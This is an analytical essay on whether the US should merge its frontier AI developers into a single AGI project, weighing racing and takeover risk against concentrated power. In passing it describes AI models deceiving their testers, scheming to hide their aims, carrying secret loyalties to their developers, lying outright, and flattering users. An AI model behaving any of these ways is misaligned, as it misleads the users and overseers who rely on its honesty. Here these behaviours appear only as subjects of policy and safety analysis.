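# One Western AGI Project or Several: Less Racing Weighed Against Concentrated Power

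## What a single Western AGI project would be

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A handful of American companies are competing with each other and with developers in China to build it. Some people who work on AI strategy want the US government to end the competition among the American companies by merging their efforts or closing all but one, so that the remaining organisation could be more careful. Their critics reply that whoever ran that organisation would control superhuman AI, and that nobody else in the West would have anything comparable to check them with.

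Most of the worry about competition concerns racing, which here means taking less care in order to reach a capability before a rival does. A company that fears losing its place may shorten its safety tests or release a model months earlier than it would like. In the worst case, this leads to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the will of the people who built them. The opposing worry is power concentration, in which a few people gain control that others can no longer check or reverse. People who take both dangers seriously can still disagree about a merger, largely because they disagree about how much it would change each danger.

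### One organisation does all the pre-training

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pre-training, which uses the most computing power. In this stage, a very large neural network predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who steals a copy of them in practice has the model without paying to train it. Later stages adapt the model to particular uses, such as conversation or programming. An organisation that trains the most capable models of its time is called a frontier developer.

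*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, calls the move to a single project "centralisation". A footnote in the LessWrong version gives two routes to it. The government could merge all the existing projects, or it could shut down every project but the leading one. A merger pools the companies' chips and staff, while a closure might leave both idle or send them elsewhere. Either way, only one Western organisation would pre-train frontier models.

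The last condition is decisive. A commenter on the LessWrong version argued that very strict regulation already amounts to centralisation, because a central body would decide who may train which models, when, and how. One of the two authors replied that they use "centralisation" only where a single project does the pre-training. Rules that enforce good safety practice don't meet that condition, nor does a regulator that must approve each new training run.

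The commenter has a point about racing. A regulator with a real veto could slow every developer at once, which is much of what people hope for from a merger. But being able to stop a model from being built is different from having the model and being able to use it. Under licensing, however strict, several organisations would still hold the weights of comparable systems, and each would have staff who understood what the others were doing. For anyone worried about power concentration, this difference is most of what matters, and the authors give it as their reason for not counting licensing as a single project.

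Two designs that Forethought sketches could be misclassified. In one, a central project does only pre-training and safety testing, and must share models close to its best with many private companies, which adapt them and sell access. Customers would see many brands, but this would still be a single project because every product would be built on weights that one organisation had produced. In the other design, several companies keep training their own models, but each needs a central body's approval before it trains a significantly more capable one. There would still be several projects, even though the government would have a lot of influence over what got built.

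How much power sole control would bring depends on how far AGI could carry its owner ahead of everyone else. People worry most that a developer will use its models for AI research, use the results to build better models, and repeat the process until nobody can catch up. The developer would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a technological or other advantage large enough to dominate all rivals. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set the threshold at complete world domination. Davidson tends to use a numerical test, which is control of more than 99% of economic output and the ability to keep it indefinitely. The number of projects may affect the size of the leader's advantage but does not determine it. A single project need not have a decisive advantage, and one company among several might conceivably gain one.

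### Why "Western" means American

The proposals for a Western project are almost entirely about the United States. Hadshar and Davidson base this focus on two assumptions. They count Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, as effectively American because most of its data centres are in the United States. They also assume that AGI will arrive too soon for any plausible developer to emerge outside the United States and China.

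The second assumption is shakier because it depends on a forecast. If it proved wrong, and serious projects emerged in Europe or in other countries allied with America, the authors think their conclusions would change little. Merging would then do more good, because governments find it harder to regulate racing across borders than within one country. It would also do more harm, because power would otherwise be spread even more widely. A merger would be less likely to happen, too.

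Every version of the idea leaves China outside the project. A merger could therefore end racing among American companies but leave racing between the United States and China unchanged, or make it worse. Much depends on the lead, which is the amount of time by which one country or developer is ahead of the next.

### How close the government could come

Governments can involve themselves in AI development to very different degrees. The loosest arrangement is a partnership, in which companies make voluntary promises and share information with officials but otherwise carry on as before. A more involved government pays for models or research under contract, as it does with the firms that build its aircraft. It could also take shares, which give it part of the profits and perhaps some votes. Nationalisation goes furthest, with the state owning the developer outright.

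Closer government involvement along this range does not by itself lead to a single project, because it does not determine how many developers pre-train frontier models. Forethought expects the US government to be heavily involved in AGI development whatever happens, for reasons of national security, and points to defence contracting and public-private partnerships as forms of involvement that leave several developers in place.

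The dependence in the other direction is stronger. Hadshar and Davidson think that either route to a single project would need substantial government involvement. Antitrust law alone makes this likely, since it would normally block a merger of the largest companies in an industry. Involvement could extend to effective nationalisation, though they consider the lower end of the range particularly likely. So a single project might well be a private company in name, with a government charter, government security and no permitted competitor.

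### How the question arose

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that recommended a government AGI project and predicted that some form of one would exist by 2027 or 2028. He argued that the state would not leave a technology of such military importance to start-ups.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its annual report for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The comparison to the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs conveys urgency, public money and a rival to beat, but it is much vaguer about how the work would be organised. Such a programme could put all the work in one laboratory, or it could pay five companies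 to go faster. Only the first would be a single project, and the second might well make racing among the five companies worse.

Hadshar and Davidson published their analysis on 3 December 2024, a few weeks after the Commission's report. Forethought introduced it by mentioning recent discussion of a Manhattan Project for AI and the lack of analysis of whether centralising would be a good idea. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising would probably do more harm than good.

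In February 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, was still using the language of the Manhattan Project. He called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", but the name referred to the existing competition among private companies and didn't imply merging them. Gibbons, writing in September 2026, considers such nuclear comparisons a poor guide to AI policy, useful only for drawing attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. Gibbons thinks the heads of the AI companies already have this kind of power, since each can decide alone to release a model that other people might use to cause mass harm. This complicates the case against a merger a little, because the alternative to one very powerful organisation is several powerful ones, each with a chief executive whom few outsiders can overrule.

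### Where things stood in late 2026

The West still had several frontier developers at the end of 2026. Leaders of the main ones signed a voluntary accord that President Donald Trump announced at the White House on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as the chief executives of Anthropic, Google and Meta, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also signed, though Nvidia matters here for the chips that others use to train their models.

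The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a committee on each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, Congress or regulators might later turn these steps into law. The accord is at the loose end of the range because each company keeps its own models and training runs, and even a binding version would regulate several projects rather than merge them.

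Five days later Trump announced a government task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Despite its name, its job is to coordinate federal work on AI and to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and it is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Other members include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds the vice president and the secretaries of defence and the Treasury. Within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027, the task force is to deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be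 responsible for.

The task force is a coordinating body, and none of these duties involves training a model or merging the companies that do. Its report could in principle recommend a closer arrangement, and the presence of intelligence and defence officials shows how far the administration treats AI as a matter of national security, but neither makes the task force a single AGI project.

Federal stakes in the AI companies would tie them more closely to the government. On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the federal government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). The idea came partly from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised it with the administration in early 2025. Under the framework they were discussing, OpenAI would donate shares to the government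 to seed a "Public Wealth Fund". A person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic was not in talks. Trump's earlier federal stakes in Intel and IBM set some precedent, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public equity in the AI companies. By early July Altman was proposing a more general version in which each leading AI company would give up a 5% stake, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

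A 5% holding in each of several companies would leave them all training their own models and competing as before. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take a 50% stake in each of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Tech Times called "effectively partial nationalization". Even this would not create a single project, but the government could then more easily combine the three companies, or tell two of them to stop pre-training.

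Outright nationalisation also has advocates on the American left. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for it on 30 October 2026 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), which describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that the public cannot leave to oligarchs. When some readers took this for a proposal to bail the companies out, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing, and proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Ackerman objects to who owns the technology, whereas the strategists who want one project are concerned with how many organisations are competing to build it.

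Nationalisation would meet Forethought's definition only if the government then brought all pre-training under one organisation. It might instead run several competing AI developers, just as the United States owns both Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two laboratories that have competed to design nuclear weapons for decades.

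## The case for one project

Some supporters of a single project want a government, rather than a company, to control the most powerful technology in the world. Others care less about who owns it, and want fewer separate attempts at something dangerous and an easier way to stop. Both groups would merge the developers, but they disagree about how fast the merged project should go.

### Who should command superintelligence

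Aschenbrenner makes the best-known argument for government control in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects AGI to lead within a few years to superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, which he thinks will decide wars. Whoever commands it will have something like a nuclear arsenal, so "this should not be under the unilateral command of a random CEO". He finds it quite plausible that the head of a private AI company could overthrow the US government. Employees couldn't prevent this by refusing to help, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. He also thinks the companies' internal controls are so weak that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed.

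Aschenbrenner argues that the government would be a safer holder of superintelligence than private companies because its restraints have lasted for centuries. The US armed forces could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country, but they are held back by laws, courts, checks and balances, and norms such as the refusal of generals to follow illegal orders. He also appeals to the principle that democratic governments should control the military. Americans don't let private companies own nuclear weapons as a check on the government, and he sees no reason to try this with superintelligence. He writes that the AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably means OpenAI's non-profit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, only for him to return within days.

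The project he describes is closer to a defence contractor than to a military unit. Cloud companies, AI developers and the government might form a joint venture, which the developers would join more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Congress, which knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, would vote to fund this one, and the Senate would confirm the key officials. Bringing in allied democracies would add more checks. After the most dangerous period, companies could develop civilian uses.

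Aschenbrenner doubts that regulating several companies would be enough, because he expects events to move too fast. He imagines decision-makers having to decide from ambiguous safety measurements whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He wants a serious chain of command to make that decision. He also believes that only the state can protect the weights from Chinese spies, and that this alone would justify a government project.

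Most of this is an argument for state control, but the government could also control several laboratories and use each to check the others' work. The argument also depends on the checks on government power surviving AI. If AI can replace a company's staff, it can presumably replace many soldiers and officials, and a president would then depend less on generals who might refuse an order. Aschenbrenner applies this reasoning to chief executives but not to presidents.

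Aschenbrenner admits that he isn't confident a government project would be competent, only that leaving superintelligence to start-ups is closer to "praying for the best". He calls competence perhaps the most important open question, and says that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would operate. Kannegieter (2024) argues that Aschenbrenner's claims about how soon AGI will arrive depend on assumptions that need more scrutiny. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and he then founded an AGI investment fund, which he launched alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund gives him a financial interest in readers believing that AGI is close, though less obviously in what they believe about who should control it.

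Some supporters of one project trust the state less. One commenter on Forethought's note didn't want whoever runs the Defense Department, or any private corporation, to control humanity's fate forever, but would still prefer almost any group of people in that position to an AI system that nobody controlled. For someone who thinks AI takeover is likely, the main attraction of a single project is that it might be able to stop development.

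### Stopping when something looks wrong

Suppose six American developers are within a few months of one another, and one of them finds that its newest model has been deceiving its testers. If that developer stops for three months to find out why, the other five carry on, perhaps with the same flaw in their models. The cautious developer loses customers and staff, and the world is hardly any safer. A single project in the same position could pause without falling behind a Western rival, using up part of the lead over China. This is what Aschenbrenner means when he writes that "we may want to 'spend some of our lead'" on safety. He points out that separate Western companies would have to coordinate to do this.

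A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note made a similar argument about early signs of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. The commenter expected a central project to be better able to do a lot of research on the problem before going further. Several developers under strong oversight might manage this too, but the commenter thought it would be much harder, especially if most technical experts stayed with the developers and few joined the oversight body.

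Financial pressure makes it even harder for a company to stop. Aaron Scher, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, has urged Anthropic to prepare a detailed plan for a long pause. He notes that AI companies raise capital on the promise of very large future profits, and that a pause would threaten this investment and the value of employees' shares. He therefore suggests that Anthropic develop income that doesn't depend on ever more capable models, such as by selling very cheap, weak ones. A project funded by Congress would avoid much of this pressure, but a private monopoly with a government charter might not, since it could still have shareholders.

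One organisation is also easier to persuade than six. Even if each of six developers were 90% likely to agree to a pause, all six would agree only 53% of the time if they decided independently. In practice, each would be more willing to stop if the others were stopping too. One of the Forethought note's two authors agreed with a commenter that a single project could be a lot easier to stop than many at once, but the commenter added that the government might find it easy to pause several projects if it already regulated them all heavily. Merging would therefore make a pause much easier than it would be in a loosely regulated industry, but perhaps only slightly easier than under a licensing system with real powers.

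The ability to pause is of little use unless a project learns of dangers in time and has decided what would make it stop. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to merge projects, but sets out what a government project would need to pause. The project would define in advance the level of risk at which development must halt. At formal checkpoints, staff would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe before starting it. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

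Under this plan, technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities, and after each set increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. OpenAI already retested its models after each doubling of effective compute, Anthropic after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one. Staff would have to report capabilities well short of those that would force a halt, so that leaders had time to think. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system that American agencies use to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

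The project's leaders might still not want to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse expects a government project to aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries, and advises its leaders to keep open the option of giving up that goal. Davidson and Hadshar are more pessimistic. They think that, even with a larger lead, slowing down might be harder for a project that politicians created to beat China. They are concerned with the crucial period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is especially valuable. Merging would remove the need for companies to agree on a pause, but it would leave the decision with one leadership, and if that leadership pressed on, no other Western developer could do better.

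### Fewer risky attempts

Scher thought that Forethought's note had missed an important argument for one project. The argument adapts Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, in which inventing things is like drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilisation. In Scher's version, each new AGI is a ball. Some are aligned, meaning that they have the goals their developers intended, and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, which makes drawing a misaligned system more likely even if nobody races. Racing adds to the danger because developers in a hurry draw more often and take less care over alignment.

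Scher thinks an aligned system usually couldn't undo the harm from a misaligned one, because attack is easier than defence. People are easy to kill, and a misaligned AI might gain control just by threatening a small number of them and their families. Terrorists often succeed, and assassins have killed about 8% of US presidents in office. To Scher, engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seem to favour the attacker so far. An aligned AGI that arrived three months before a misaligned one would therefore not help much.

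Elsewhere on LessWrong, Scher applies similar reasoning to weapons. Superintelligent AI might produce a hundred years of technological progress in five, including many very lethal inventions. A misaligned system would need only one that worked, so aligned systems would have to find a defence against every one in time. Scher points out that the world has come close to nuclear war several times, and doubts that people would survive a series of comparable dangers within a few years.

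This is an intuition about technologies that mostly don't exist yet, and the assassinations of presidents are weak evidence for it, since the United States survived them all. Scher also accepts that killing everyone with current technology would be pretty hard. The defences Scher expects to work, such as a treaty banning advanced AI or central control over who may use the most powerful computers, mostly look like forms of centralisation.

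Scher uses a 5% risk of misalignment as an example of a gamble that people should take no more often than necessary. If the projects' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n projects causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the risk for each project. If p is 5%, that chance is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

In the formula, risk grows with the number of systems built, and one project can build many. A single project that built ten AGI systems one after another, at an independent 5% risk each, would carry a 40% risk, more than six projects that built one each. Merging the developers therefore doesn't help if the merged project builds as many systems as the separate companies would have. Scher's proposal avoids this problem by having the project inspect each new system carefully, use any aligned ones for research that improves the odds, and build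 another only when it is confident that the next system will be aligned too.

### Whether one success can rescue the rest

Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts to get alignment right, and that going from one project to two or three isn't obviously harmful. She worried more about a misaligned AI with no equals than about one in a world with powerful aligned systems.

Scher was assuming that "one bad apple spoils the bunch", but Davidson thought it also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". One responsible developer might find and share an alignment method that keeps working as models become more capable. It might run experiments showing that standard training produces AI systems that seek power, which would give regulators and every other developer a reason to act. Or it might show that a company can develop AGI safely and still make money, which would leave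 its rivals no excuse for developing it unsafely.

Davidson compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with one project that has a two-in-five chance of solving it, and thought the odds were better with the five. If each of five projects independently has a 40% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%, compared with 40% for a single project.

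Both sums exaggerate the effect of adding projects if the projects tend to succeed or fail together. The developers train similar neural networks in similar ways, read much of the same research and hire one another's staff. Scher described the draws only as "somewhat independent". Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the methods everyone uses have a serious flaw, and that there is no risk without it. If the flaw exists, each project has a 50% chance of catastrophe. The risk for any one project is still 5%, but the risk for six is only 10%, compared with 26% if their risks were independent.

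Shared difficulty weakens Davidson's side even more. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can solve the problem in time, and that otherwise each project has an 80% chance of success. Each project still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the five succeeds falls from 92% to 50%. The table compares these two examples with the calculations that assume the projects' chances are independent.

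| Number of projects | At least one catastrophe: independent risks | At least one catastrophe: shared flaw possible | At least one success: independent chances | At least one success: problem may be insoluble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 14% | 9% | 78% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 92% | 50% |
| 6 | 26% | 10% | 95% | 50% |

Even if the projects are independent, the two calculations can't settle the argument, because some projects may succeed while others fail. Suppose that any of Davidson's five projects that fails to solve alignment builds a misaligned AGI anyway. There is then a 92% chance of at least one success, a 99% chance of at least one failure, and about a 91% chance of both. The outcome then depends on whether the successful developers can make the misaligned systems safe, or defend everyone against them, before those systems do irreversible harm.

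In a debate with Davidson, Scher estimated a 75% chance that an alignment solution, if one were found and shared, would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe, but only a 30% chance for convincing experiments and 20% for good examples of safe practice. Sharing a solution would mean giving valuable secrets to competitors, and Scher had seen little sign over the previous year of companies sharing safety research that was useful for products. Experiments might gain one to three years if they persuaded competitors to slow down. If the government had to stop the other developers, that would be centralisation in many respects.

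Davidson answered that a developer with an aligned AGI could use it to test other companies' systems even if it kept its method secret. The developer could also prove to customers that its own system was aligned, and win business from rivals that couldn't. Scher expected fewer than 500 people to be able to follow such a proof. Davidson thought that might be enough, since most people would defer to a regulator or a government testing institute. On experiments, Davidson said that there was then almost no evidence of AI systems seeking power by default, and that strong evidence would change attitudes everywhere. Picking one of the top five developers at random and closing the rest would make it less likely that anyone would find such evidence.

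Davidson provisionally concluded that the good apple outweighs the bad one by a large margin now and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design weapons capable of ending the world. If this is right, a merger would make more sense late than early. Aschenbrenner wants it early, because a project needs a couple of years to improve its security and build a working organisation. Scher disagreed with Davidson's conclusion but came away from the exchange somewhat more hopeful about experimental evidence.

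Later, Scher asked whether Davidson's views had changed. By then, several companies had released models that blatantly lied, including OpenAI's o3, and many customers, Scher among them, had switched to them because they were more capable. This made Scher somewhat more doubtful that consumers would push companies towards safety. OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, but Scher pointed out that a seriously misaligned model would probably behave well in everyday use, so customers wouldn't notice a problem.

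Davidson agreed, but didn't think an ordinary government-led project would do much better, although a well-designed one with responsible leaders could. Other conversations had also made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but now added that two were probably better than six. This concedes much of the argument about risky attempts, since it would favour merging six projects into two. The remaining disagreement is about whether to go from two to one. If each project carried an independent 5% risk, doing so would cut the total risk from just under 10% to 5%, a slightly larger reduction than from removing any earlier project.

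### Slowness as a benefit

In a comment on Forethought's note, John Wentworth argued that centralising would probably slow progress in AI capabilities massively, and called this the most important consideration the note had missed. His example was nuclear fusion research, which he said slowed drastically after the field centralised, though another commenter blamed the slowdown on a lack of suitable materials and electronics.

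Davidson and Hadshar had mentioned bureaucracy in their note, but only as a reason a merger might fail to increase America's lead over China. Davidson acknowledged that the delay it causes could count in favour of a merger by giving researchers more time to solve alignment. He called that position reasonable but didn't share it. He thought bureaucracy makes people slower and less competent at everything, including safety work, and he would rather have capable people choose which work to put first.

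A merged project would not necessarily be slower. One commenter expected it to be, because research speed depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and debugging, and a lone project would probably make them less well than the best of several competing companies. Another expected it to be faster, because it would have the companies' pooled chips and more money to spend. As the only seller of AGI, it could charge very high prices, and as the only employer, it could pay its researchers less.

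People who want a merger because it would cause delay therefore want nearly the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wants. He would use every available chip to build AGI fast, so that America has a lead it can use later. A project could in principle do both, by moving quickly until it was well ahead and then deliberately slowing down. But bureaucratic delay begins on the first day and uses up the lead before anyone knows what the time is needed for.

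Who was in charge would also matter a great deal. Aschenbrenner writes that the government will be needed whichever administration is in office. Another commenter started drafting a post much like Davidson and Hadshar's note, but dropped it after deciding that President Trump would choose a project leader who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

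## The case for several projects

If a president put a reckless person in charge of one of six American developers, the other five could keep working carefully, and their staff could warn the public about the sixth. If there were only one project, no other American developers could do this. Davidson and Hadshar accept that merging would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but they think the merged project would hold far more power than any one of several projects. It would have no Western rivals, less reason to sell advanced AI to everyone else, and closer ties to the US government.

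### Fewer people who could expose wrongdoing

A merged project would get part of its extra power from pooled chips, money and researchers. But the loss of rivals also matters, because rivals can expose one another. Only people who have built a frontier model can judge whether someone else's is safe, or whether its developer is telling the truth about it. Most of these people work for frontier developers, which gives them a commercial reason to point out a competitor's failings. After a merger, nearly all of them would work for the project they might need to expose.

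Davidson and Hadshar also think competitors have to reassure their customers. A company choosing between two AI systems can ask each seller for evidence that its system will serve the buyer's interests rather than the seller's. They worry especially about secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve particular people while appearing to serve everyone. For example, an AI adviser might slant its advice slightly towards its developer's interests. A monopolist could refuse to provide any evidence about this because its customers would have no other seller to choose.

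Rivals are an imperfect check, though. They can test a competitor's product once it is on sale, but they can't see how it was trained or which models the competitor keeps for its own use. Staff who change jobs take some of this knowledge with them, but they might never have heard of a secret loyalty that only a few insiders knew about.

### Who gets to use the best models

Competition usually leads companies to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money. Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to face much less of this pressure, so the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. In December 2025, Hadshar compared this AI to human workers when speaking to Zershaaneh Qureshi of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Organisations with the best AI might in effect become ten or a hundred times larger, while those without it stayed the same size. A court or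 a newspaper that had to rely on its human staff would find it very hard to keep such a project in check.

Oscar, a commenter on the Forethought note, doubted that a monopolist would sell less. Several companies offer comparably good models, so the price of using one has fallen to roughly what it costs to run, and some versions are free. Oscar thought Meta had probably given its model weights away because few people would have paid for its models. A single project with a big lead could charge far more than its costs, and might have to if the government didn't want to fund it. This would give it a stronger financial reason to sell than any competitor has now.

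Oscar imagined five equally advanced projects that all sold nothing. Suppose it costs $10 million to set up a sales operation, with a website, manuals and a team to watch for misuse. A company that is alone in the market makes $100 million. If several companies enter, they undercut one another until none makes a profit on its sales, and each loses the $10 million it spent on setup. All five might expect this and stay out without discussing it.

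One of the note's authors replied that any of the five could start selling at any time, and that they would all need revenue eventually. Oscar didn't think the scenario likely either, since the set-up costs might be low and the first seller tends to keep an advantage, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The example's numbers support the sceptics. If the $100 million is a year's income, a company with the market to itself would earn back its $10 million in just over five weeks.

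A company can also be eager to sell without wanting to sell to everyone. Suppose 100 million people are interested in an AI service, the most that each would pay is spread evenly between nothing and $100 a month, and each customer costs $10 a month to serve. Competing sellers would push the price down to about $10, and 90 million people would buy. A monopolist charging everyone the same price would earn the most at $55, and only 45 million people would buy. Its profit would be about $2 billion a month, so Oscar is right that it would be eager to sell. But half of the people who would have bought at $10 would go without the service, and the rest would pay more than five times as much.

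A monopolist could win back some of those customers with a cheaper, weaker model. The reply to Oscar was that a project far ahead could go further, selling only weaker models at a large mark-up and keeping the best ones to extend its lead. Oscar mostly accepted this, but pointed out that the project would still be giving up a lot of money. It would keep its best model to itself only if using the model for its own research and planning was worth more than selling access. That might well be the case for a project that hoped to improve its AI much faster than anyone else could.

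Competition doesn't always prevent hoarding either. Adam Thierer notes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Anthropic warned its Claude Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. Anthropic held Mythos back out of caution, whereas a monopolist might hold a model back to protect its position, but in both cases customers go without the model while the developer can use it.

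The delay was fairly short, however. By June 2026 Anthropic had customers for a model called Mythos 5. Competition may be part of the reason, because a developer that holds back its best model for a year risks losing business to a rival that releases first, while a monopolist faces no such risk. Several projects would therefore probably shorten the gap between the best models and the ones on sale, but they wouldn't close it, and a gap of a few months matters more as AI improves faster. They would still preserve developers' ability to judge one another. Even if every developer kept its best model to itself, each would have a model comparable to the others' and would know roughly what they could do with theirs.

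### One president

The US government would probably be closely involved however many projects there were, but Davidson and Hadshar point out that its attention is limited and that there is only one president. Six developers would have to share that attention, while a single project would get all of it. The project could then draw on more of the state's other resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. The company running the project would be less likely to refuse an improper request from officials, and officials would be less likely to investigate the company.

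Aschenbrenner wants a government project because he thinks the state is the safer holder of superintelligence. Hadshar told Qureshi there was no robust answer to whether we should trust companies or governments more. Some people would rather have Google as dictator of the world than the US government, because they think governments are inefficient and have bad incentives. Others would choose the government, because it represents people and has stronger checks on its power. Keeping the developers separate from the government, and from each other, at least avoids relying entirely on one of these answers.

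The separation is only partial even with several developers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) recount on the website Lawfare. The department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. One government could evidently cut much of the world off from a company's best products overnight. But the order applied to one company, and foreign customers could still turn to its competitors. If a single project had been the only Western source of frontier models, the same order would have left those customers with no comparable Western model.

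In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar describe one situation in which merging would spread power out. Separate American companies might get so far ahead of China that America could dominate the world. If merging slowed them down enough for China to keep up, neither country would end up with all the power. Several things would have to be true at once, and Davidson and Hadshar give this possibility little weight.

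### The value of many centres of power

Extreme concentration of power could let a small group seize permanent control, but Davidson and Hadshar think it would do harm even if nobody attempted a coup. They consider it unfair that most people would have less influence over the future and less chance to flourish. They also think humanity would be less likely to reflect collectively and explore many different kinds of future.

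The claim about reflection depends on how little anyone knows about what would make a good long-term future. If many groups with different beliefs have the means to try out their ideas, people can compare the results, argue about them and change their minds. A small group in control of everything might commit the world to its first idea and never find out it was wrong. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she is frightened by proposals to work out what the best thing is and then devote all resources to making it. She doesn't think this approach is robust, and she values diversity for its own sake. She thinks even an enlightened welfare state that kept everyone comfortable would be much less good than a future people had chosen through proper representation and debate.

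Rivals also make bad governments easier to get rid of. Hadshar points out that other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union fell partly because it visibly competed with countries that had different systems. If one group controlled the whole world, it would have no rivals to conquer or outperform it.

Some readers of the note thought pluralism was a poor principle for dangerous technology. One said they wouldn't want other weapons of mass destruction to be pluralised. Hadshar and Davidson don't want that either, and they hope regulation and good security can restrict the most dangerous technologies without reducing the number of developers or people's access to safe uses of AI. They admit this may not be possible. That depends partly on whether AI makes attack or defence easier, which nobody knows yet.

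Another reader argued that AI capabilities would eventually spread and that people could wait a few more years for them. The authors answered that they were worried about the wait only because the people with advanced AI would have an enormous advantage over everyone else during those years, and might use it to make the advantage permanent. The reader still thought the danger of totalitarianism mattered far more than access, while the authors thought even brief unequal access would make totalitarianism more likely.

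Keeping several American companies does not by itself produce much pluralism. The companies hire similar people and answer to the same government. If they kept their best systems to themselves, five of them would add only a little variety to the world's ideas about its future. Most of the benefit that Davidson and Hadshar hope for would come from everyone else being able to use advanced AI, so this argument depends on their prediction that competition will widen access.

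### Power over people who never agreed to it

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner control over the world and corrupts those who use it. Davidson and Hadshar helped with the essay, so it isn't independent support for the view in their Forethought note. But it adds two arguments that they hardly touch on, about legitimacy and what power does to the people who have it.

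Cotton-Barratt argues that there is something wrong with gathering enough power to take over the world, however good the intentions, because every other country, organisation and person suddenly loses the ability to resist without being consulted. By contrast, he regards persuading people to share your values, or earning money by selling them things they want, as legitimate ways to gain influence. In a discussion of *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* on LessWrong, he explained that he meant his objection to hold more or less regardless of the consequences. He thinks an international coalition would be better than one company or country, but would still lack legitimacy without the consent of its citizens, which would be hard to obtain early in a period of very fast AI progress.

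Everybody else would also be at the project's mercy. Cotton-Barratt compares this to slavery, which is bad even when the master is kind, and notes that the idea resembles the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination. On this view, people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. So a project that gave everyone free AI and generous incomes would still wrong them, because it could stop whenever it liked.

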